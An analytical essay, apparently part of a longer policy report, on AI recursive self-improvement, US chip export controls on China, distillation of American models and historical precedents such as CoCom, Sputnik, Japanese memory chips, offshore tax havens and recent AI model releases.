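Some of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about whether there is a threshold. On one view, AI speeds up research modestly as long as people remain involved, and much more once it can do all the research itself. The first country to reach that point could pull away within months. Amodei's proposed speed limits assume such a threshold. Others, like Mazarr, expect many small steps.

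Sytsma's upper limit for λx shows how many guesses the threshold view can involve. He starts with Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling developers' computing power every six months. Automating AI research might make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that it becomes four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. That gives a limit of about 0.5. If only a twentieth of the extra speed remained, the limit would be about 0.1, and a lead would grow much more slowly.

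Gradual progress can also lead to a sudden change in who wins. If λx rises slowly from −0.1 to 0.1 as AI takes over more research, leads that used to fade begin to grow, even though no single model is a breakthrough. RAND notes that Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology improved continuously. A government watching for a single breakthrough might miss the change.

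The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up its own development, and he can observe his company's research directly. But the best Chinese models are still only about six months behind the American ones. If an American developer had begun to pull away, that gap should eventually widen, though a few months may be too soon to see it. If both countries sped up together, China could also remain six months behind while the difference in ability grew much larger, because each six months would bring more progress.

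Economic data show no explosion so far. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The average since 1947 is 3.1%. The economist James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was making a big contribution, but that much of the spending went on imported equipment, so the net addition to GDP was more modest. A single quarter of growth at this rate is well within the normal range. Normal growth is also compatible with rapid progress in software, because Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and move more slowly.

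### Why most economists expect much less

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, according to Coefficient Giving. They are cautious because many parts of the economy are hard to automate. If machines make everything else cheap, people spend more of their money on the remaining work, and the slowest tasks limit total output. Laws may reserve some of those tasks for people, and customers may prefer a human for others, such as teaching yoga. Even if a robot could do a job well, somebody would first have to build it, find it a power supply and reorganise the workplace around it.

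People who take AI more seriously don't all expect explosive growth either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts forecast growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050, and economists and skilled forecasters expected less. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, growth reaches 18% once machines can do every task, based on a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh. The scenario's author thinks mainstream economists are too sceptical and that people who expected powerful AI have had the better record over the past five years. But that record is mostly of predicting what AI can do, which is easier than predicting how quickly businesses will change because of it.

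With slower growth, the haven would have almost no chance of overtaking anyone. Even if the US economy didn't grow at all, the UAE would need 24 years to catch up at 18% annual growth, and 82 years at 5%. Other governments could change their own rules long before then, whatever they thought of the risks.

The UAE is not close to either path yet. In January, forecasters expected it to be among the fastest-growing major economies of 2026, but disruption from the war with Iran has since outweighed anything its data centres could add. The IMF now expects growth of 0.2% in 2026 and 7.3% in 2027 (Rahman, 2026, *IMF puts UAE back into growth territory for 2026*). Even if the UAE sustained 7.3% growth, its economy would take almost ten years to double.

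## Do controls slow a rising country or make it self-reliant?

A haven's need for imports gives other countries power over it only if they can withhold those imports. China is the only large country on which anyone has tried this with AI. Four years after the United States first restricted chip sales to China, supporters and critics of the controls can both point to evidence for their view, partly because they are considering different years.

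### What each side expects

A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sets out the argument of those who support controls, which is that China lacks the best chip-making machines, so its chips are weaker, its developers depend on computing they rent abroad, and their models lag. If this is right, closing the remaining leaks should soon widen the gap in computing and then the gap in models.

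Critics expect the controls to create a competitor. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, doubts about future American supplies pushed Chinese firms towards Huawei, which expanded its research and production. If the critics are right, Chinese chip output would grow faster when controls tighten, and Chinese buyers would avoid even the American chips they can legally get. There is some evidence of such switching. Federal Reserve researchers cited by Lawfare found that Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with others, including domestic ones, and that chip controls cut the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion.

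Both predictions could come true, because the controls might delay China by several years but eventually leave it with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War controls, collects early descriptions of American sanctions on Huawei as a "lethal blow" that left the company "crippled", but Huawei is now China's leading designer of AI chips. It is hard to know how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips under its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015.

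### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would affect the compute gap by 2030, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, Chinese firms can rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States limits remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

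| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030 in every case, the ratios give Chinese firms 20 or 33 units under the transactional policy and 6 or 20 under strict enforcement, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Fast growth adds about 14 units under either policy, but it matters most under strict enforcement because Chinese firms have so little other computing power.

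Strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth leads to the same fivefold gap as the transactional policy with slow growth. If strict enforcement caused the fast growth, the United States would have given up the revenue and gained no extra lead by 2030. But strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 14 fewer units if Chinese output would have grown at the same rate anyway. Hawks and doves therefore disagree largely about whether tighter controls speed up Chinese production, and by how much.

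In 2027, Chinese firms would have about 8 units of computing for every 100 American ones under strict enforcement, and 14 under the transactional policy. Someone who expects full recursive self-improvement next year will care much more about that difference than about the 2030 figures. The transactional figures also include computing that American companies own and could switch off, so China would be weaker in a crisis than a threefold gap suggests.

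Rhodium thinks an inconsistent course between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Other models produce very different ratios. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it banned all chip exports in 2026 and nobody smuggled any. Selling China the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia chip, would reduce the ratio to less than four. The Institute counts newly acquired chips, while Rhodium counts all installed chips, so their ratios are not directly comparable.

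### What Huawei can make

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips to Nvidia's six million, and its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total output.

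The main obstacle is China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030. Huawei can make its chips bigger, but this raises costs and causes more defects. It plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia reportedly intends to do so two years earlier. Huawei is also wiring 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's fastest links join 72. That helps make up for weak chips, though data moves more slowly between chips that are far apart.

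ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* similarly forecasts that China won't make a chip as good as Nvidia's 2022 H100 until late 2027. Such comparisons are rough. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100 but the older 910C at 0.76, probably because the two figures refer to different kinds of arithmetic.

The shortage of chipmaking machines weakens the critics' argument. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but they don't help it much while it cannot make enough chips for them. Their money could still pay for research that removes the bottleneck in the 2030s. The controls on chips and on machines therefore depend on each other, because if China could buy the machines, a ban on Nvidia's chips would send Huawei customers it could supply.

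*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has every reason to stress Chinese progress, yet it quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang named advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. SMIC's capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September, but that figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI.

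### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest data centres running Chinese chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to count the cooling units on the campus's buildings, works out how much power each building could use, and estimates how many chips would fit. It concludes that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye project that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028.

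Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the national gap, which Epoch AI estimates at about sevenfold, based on compute added since 2022. But the existing stock of Huawei chips may make China's factories look more capable than they are. ChinaTalk raised the possibility that TSMC made more of those chips than outsiders assume, which would mean that SMIC was struggling.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is moving towards Huawei's chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. With each chip counted as half an H100, they would provide about as much computing power as Horinger does now. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers have become reluctant to use American chips even when licences allow it, as critics of the controls predicted.

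Chinese chips can already run some advanced models. Tao reports that one open-source project lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems, and an analyst he quotes thinks domestic chips can handle many jobs that involve running models. Training a new frontier model is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Controls may therefore delay China's best models for years but do little to stop Chinese companies from using AI.

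### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have not had to rely on Huawei alone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings, and Nvidia's chips do more work per watt.

Some of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where it was made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's records, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that China can buy legally. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an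 average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and his colleagues put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their 1.5-gigawatt estimate also uses private data, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Renting chips has been at least as important. Before the November rule, Chinese companies could use foreign computing equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, and they were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited by ServerNews. Somala and Bye estimate that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will equal about 750,000 H100s. Losing access to rented chips would therefore deprive China of more computing power than Huawei adds in a year, which helps explain why the gap widens so quickly in Rhodium's strict scenario.

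The November rule and Nvidia's own precautions are already causing difficulties for Chinese companies. InternetUA's *Обмеження США на чипи Nvidia збільшать відставання Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tencent expects its model training to slow and that financing delays have held up ByteDance's planned 300-megawatt data centre in Brazil. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until its own chips can cover part of the shortage.

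Moonshot AI expects to release a major model every 12 months instead of every six if it loses all its overseas computing. Its latest model would then be six months old on average instead of three. If each release still came as close to the frontier as before, its average lag would grow by about three months, which gives a rough idea of how much the gap in models could widen. This is consistent with the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

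### The gap between models

The gap between China's best models and the leading US ones has narrowed, widened and narrowed again since 2022. If controls had steadily held China back, the gap should have kept widening. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) tracks this gap on Epoch AI's capability index, where the points up to 2025 are approximate readings from a chart.

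| Date | US lead on the index |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points |
| January 2025 | about 3 points |
| November 2025 | about 9 points |
| Kimi K3 against Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 5 points |

Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage and found that it averaged 10 to 15% in the year before mid-2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). InternetUA reports that the gap had fallen to 3% by September.

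Hawks can reply that the controls had hardly begun to work. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model closest to the frontier in January 2025, was built on a model that DeepSeek had trained on about 2,000 H800s, weakened chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Smuggling and rentals then made up for some of the chips China could no longer buy. So the record up to September 2026 mostly reflects leaky controls, and it is too early to judge tighter ones.

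The choice of test also affects how close China looks. DeepSeek's own results placed its V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months, based partly on tests that outsiders had not seen. Developers can tune a model to published questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

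Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. A government worried about military uses should put little weight on a single overall score.

### Chips or distillation?

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American models. If distillation explains most of the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models, chip controls may have worked better than the size of the gap suggests, and better safeguards on American models would matter more than tighter export rules.

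SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone cannot separate distillation from China's own engineering. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek came closest to the frontier in January 2025, and Moonshot did in mid-2026. These counts give no sign that the heaviest user gained the most, but they cover different periods and only one American developer, so they don't show that distillation is unimportant.

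A source told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation have already helped to delay Z.AI's flagship model, and that the computing restrictions could now push its launch into 2027. The estimated doubling of Moonshot's release interval reflects only the loss of computing power. Both kinds of restriction seem to cause delay, but because they tightened at about the same time, it will be hard to tell which caused any wider gap in 2027.

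The distinction matters most if American developers slow down, as Amodei wants. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the key question is how the gap would change during such a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled models. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it would help China less as it caught up with American models that had stopped improving. Chips would still help it move ahead.

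### CoCom

For over 40 years, the Western allies tried to slow the Soviet Union with export controls. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. It had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and any member could block an exception. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

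American controls at the height of the Cold War aimed to delay rivals and keep the United States several years ahead, according to a book by the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, introduced by Phenomenal World (2023). War on the Rocks recounts that in 1976 a task force led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, wanted the controls to focus on critical technologies instead of finished products. The same reasoning favours controlling chip-making machines today, because a country that has the machines can keep making chips instead of buying each one.

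CoCom probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, though it is hard to say by how much. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, but IBM had moved on by the time the copies worked. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), blames much of the lag on copying itself. Engineers can't learn how to mass-produce a chip just by stealing one, and it may be obsolete before they work out how. The Soviet industry also served mainly the military and had few demanding civilian customers. China has a huge civilian market and many competing technology companies, so it might make better use of the same amount of time.

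Simpler products were easier to replace. In 1962 the United States persuaded its NATO allies to stop selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline. This delayed the pipeline, probably by about a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production. Allies also lost patience with controls that reduced their trade. For several years CoCom restricted more exports to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed.

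The best-known breach came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could shape large submarine propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. The exporters got their Japanese licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. CoCom learned about the sale in late 1985 from an employee of a trading company involved in it, and Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

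American politicians claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. But the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had been selling Moscow secrets that showed how easily Americans could track them. Norwegian police later found that other Western companies had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. As with distillation, it was easier to prove the breach than to measure its effect.

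The sale violated CoCom's rules and badly damaged trust among its members, but it did not break up the committee. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in 1987, the US Congress imposed sanctions on the companies in 1988, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Cold War ended. In the Megaspeed case, officials again had to rely on what companies told them about shipments that had already left. Controls on China are harder to sustain, since China buys far more from the West than the Soviet Union did and can withhold rare earths in return.

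### A haven with no chip industry

A small haven could not respond to controls as China has, because it would have no companies like Huawei or SMIC to expand and would need decades to build them. In Rhodium's terms, its domestic production would be close to zero, so its chip supply would depend on whether another country was willing and able to sell to it.

China would be the obvious supplier. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in the Rhodium study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, leads in energy and is level with the advanced democracies in AI models, but is well behind in chips and cloud computing.

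Replacing the 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States authorised for G42 in 2025 would take about 245,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, if each GB300 does as much work as a B300. That is about a sixth of what Huawei will make in 2026. On the same assumption, replacing Qatar's full quota of 300,000 chips would take 2.1 million Huawei chips, more than the company's output for the year. China's own developers want those chips too, so a haven could not count on getting many before the end of the decade.

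Chinese chips would still suit a haven better than they suit China's frontier developers. A state that wanted to use AI to direct workers and robots could download a finished open-weight model and run it on Chinese chips, which Huawei's hardware already does fairly well. If Huawei's output grows as quickly as in Rhodium's more optimistic case, by 2030 the United States could lose much of its power to stop a haven, even if it kept a large lead over China.

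Smuggled chips would also matter more in a small country. The 1.5 gigawatts of chips that Nanos and his colleagues think reached China would be more than seven times the first 200 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus. The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip imports in most countries partly to leave fewer spare chips in circulation, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. But a haven would struggle to hide that many chips once it was using them, because its cooling towers would be visible in satellite images, as Horinger's are. Other governments would then know how many chips it had, though by then an embargo could only stop it from getting more.

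## What governments did after earlier technology shocks

An embargo can come too late, so how quickly a government responds matters as much as which response it chooses. No government has faced a haven growing as fast as the one Shulman describes. But a rival's rocket, an ally's chip factories and offshore banking on small islands have all surprised governments, as have several AI models since January 2025.

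### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. It was an 84-kilogram ball with a radio transmitter inside. Americans worried more about the rocket, because one that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters five days later that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had reasons for calm that he could not share. American spy planes had been photographing Soviet sites since 1956, and the US Army had a rocket that could probably have launched a satellite a year earlier.

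This reassured few Americans. On 3 November 1957 the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, six times as heavy and carrying a dog, and four days later Eisenhower announced on television that he was appointing a full-time science adviser. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad. The second succeeded on 31 January 1958, less than four months after the first Sputnik.

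The measures that lasted all date from 1958. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, in February. Congress created NASA in July and passed the National Defense Education Act in September. The act provided about $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science and languages. By 1966, NASA was receiving more than 4% of federal spending. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

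The United States also badly misjudged Soviet missiles. In late 1957 American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. A secret panel urged Eisenhower to spend an extra $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, but he rejected most of the proposal. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States had fallen behind. In September 1961, after spy satellites began sending back good photographs, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number seems to have been four.

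The United States nevertheless went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, expanded its own force and passed the American total around 1970. Historians disagree about how far one build-up caused the other, but the sequence resembles the self-fulfilling race that Mateusz fears in AI. The two governments did agree to ban nuclear weapons in orbit, but only in 1967, ten years after Sputnik.

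Sputnik is a good guide to how voters and legislators react to a rival's success, but it is of little use for estimating what a country would lose by coming second in AI. The United States lost almost nothing by reaching orbit four months after the Soviet Union. It even benefited, because Sputnik had crossed other countries without their permission, which made it easier for American spy satellites to do the same. If AI were improving itself, a four-month delay could be far more serious. Anyone with the right radio could also confirm that Sputnik was in orbit, whereas governments have to judge a new AI model from tests whose results often conflict.

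### Japan's memory chips

An ally's technological gains can also provoke a response. In the 1970s American companies dominated the market for DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Japanese firms, helped by a government-backed research programme and plentiful bank loans, learned to make these chips more cheaply and with fewer defects. Their share of world sales rose from less than a third in the late 1970s to about three-quarters in 1986. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM in 1985.

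In June 1985 the American chip makers' trade association asked the US government to challenge Japan's barriers to foreign chips, and the American memory maker Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). The two governments signed an agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to stop the dumping, both in the United States and in other countries. In a confidential letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

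Within months the US government decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement. In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers, televisions and power tools. He left out memory chips, which American computer makers needed. American officials also objected when the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild, a pioneering Silicon Valley chip maker, and Fujitsu withdrew its bid in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to the French-controlled company Schlumberger, so their objection was not simply to foreign ownership.

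The US government also paid for research. Fourteen American companies founded a consortium called Sematech in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Sharing results probably saved the companies from duplicating one another's work.

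Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20% at the end of 1992, and American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales the following year. Much of the American recovery came from microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and most of the companies never returned to making memory chips. Higher memory prices after the agreement hurt American computer makers and attracted South Korean competitors. This helped South Korea overtake Japan in memory chips, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker.

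Japan gave way partly because it relied on the United States for defence and for customers. The UAE and Singapore are in a similar position today, but China is not. Nearly two years passed between the first complaint and the tariffs. The delay cost companies money but did not endanger the United States, because the dispute was over market share in a product that American engineers understood well. Two years would be a very long time to wait if a country's AI were already designing its successor.

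### Offshore finance

The closest precedent for a small, lightly regulated state that gains advanced AI is the offshore financial centre. Places such as the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Switzerland attracted foreign money with some mixture of low taxes, secrecy and easy registration. The Cayman Islands, which still have fewer than 100,000 people, became one of the world's largest banking centres. Their residents grew rich by Caribbean standards, while larger countries lost tax revenue.

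The first important American response to tax havens was a change to US tax law. President Kennedy asked Congress to act against the havens in April 1961. Eighteen months later, Congress made American companies pay tax immediately on some of their foreign subsidiaries' income, rather than when they brought the money home. This required no help from the havens. A government worried about an AI haven could likewise restrict what its own companies build there.

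Joint action took much longer. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on harmful tax competition, and in June 2000 it named 35 tax havens. In 2001 a new American administration withdrew its support for part of the campaign. Most of the havens then got off the list by promising to answer requests for information, and by April 2002 only seven remained. The promises changed little for someone with a secret account, because a tax office had to suspect a particular person before it could ask.

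After the financial crisis of 2008, governments had more need of the tax revenue they were losing to havens. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and threatened sanctions against havens that did not cooperate. Havens hurried to sign treaties on exchanging information. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman used bank data to track how depositors responded. Many moved their money to havens that had signed fewer treaties, and few brought it home. The havens that cooperated least gained customers, as we would expect from Shulman's argument about permissive countries.

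Threatening banks worked better than threatening the tax havens themselves. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped clients evade tax. A year later Congress passed FATCA, a law that required foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, including interest, and hardly any international bank could afford that. Other governments copied the idea, and in 2017 tax offices began to exchange account details automatically under a common standard that more than 100 jurisdictions now follow.

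The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade. Offshore wealth had not shrunk relative to the world economy, so the havens had kept most of their business despite losing much of their secrecy. The United States never joined the common standard that its own law had inspired, and has become an attractive place for foreigners to hide money.

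Governments can use access to advanced chips to pressure an AI haven, much as they used access to dollars to pressure foreign banks. A data centre is also harder to move than a bank deposit. But larger states could take 55 years to deal with tax havens, from the first American law to the automatic exchanges, because the havens cost them only revenue. An AI haven that started with an economy the size of the UAE's and doubled its output every year would match today's American economy in about six years. Other governments would also find it harder to sustain a boycott of an industrial haven, because it would make new goods that their people wanted to buy, whereas a tax haven gets most of its income by diverting money from elsewhere.

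### DeepSeek-R1 and the H20

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump began his second term. R1 worked through problems step by step, came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and was free to download. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead over China at three years or more, and treats R1 as the most notable sign that it had shrunk to months. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. The same day, Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

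The earliest official measures restricted DeepSeek's app. The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January not to use it, Italy's data protection authority blocked it on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. These governments were worried about where users' data went. They could not stop people from running the model itself on their own computers.

Soon after R1's release, members of Congress called for limits on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2023 export rules. The H20 was poor at training models but good at running ones like R1, which produce a lot of text before they answer. On 9 April, 79 days after the release, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. R1 was probably not the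 only reason for the decision, since officials had been considering such a limit before it appeared.

The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20s to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, so lifting the ban did little to restore Nvidia's sales. The ban was too short to show whether losing H20s slowed any Chinese developer. The US government had traded a control on technology for minerals, and did so again that November with the Affiliates Rule.

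### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Chow, the new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to many people in Washington to have cut the American lead from months to weeks. Later tests, especially of hacking ability, put K3 further behind than that. American officials responded within a week, but at first only with accusations and threats.

TechNews' *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁* (2026) reported on 22 July that Bessent had announced that the government would investigate whether Chinese developers were distilling American models, and had raised the possibility of sanctions. The same day, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's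 chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

China's commerce ministry replied on Monday 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the full statement into English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies relied on distillation but claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry was arguing that the practice was common in both countries even as it denied the charge.

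The ministry argued that Chinese models followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but Anthropic withdrew it from 12 June to 1 July, so the public had been able to use it for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. That left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result, which makes Fable 5 unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability. Copying is still possible, because developers can use distillation in the last stage of training, after they have built most of the model, and Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for much longer.

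According to Chow, Washington was also unsure how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Restricting Chinese models would have hurt some American businesses. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to open-source models from China.

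The public advisory on distillation followed in September and the remote-access rule in November, about four months after K3. The rule could do much more to slow Moonshot than the accusations did. But it addressed chip rentals, which had worried American officials for years, so K3 may have affected its timing more than its contents.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Three months before K3, a sudden gain by an American company forced US allies as well as rivals to react. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

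Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Leicht notes that the first list included no companies or governments from outside the United States.

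US officials reacted on the day of the announcement. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which helps explain how quickly they met.

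Britain responded in eight days. On 15 April, two ministers wrote to business leaders that the government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other model it had tested (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The institute estimated that frontier models' abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. The ministers had little new to recommend. They asked companies to discuss security at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings of attacks. Britain could judge the threat quickly because it already had an institute for testing models, but it still depended on Anthropic for the best defensive tool.

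Governments then wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but could not compel the company to provide it. Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions the model within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European institution that had it, according to Reuters reporting in techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. South Korea's financial regulator met security officials from the firms it supervises.

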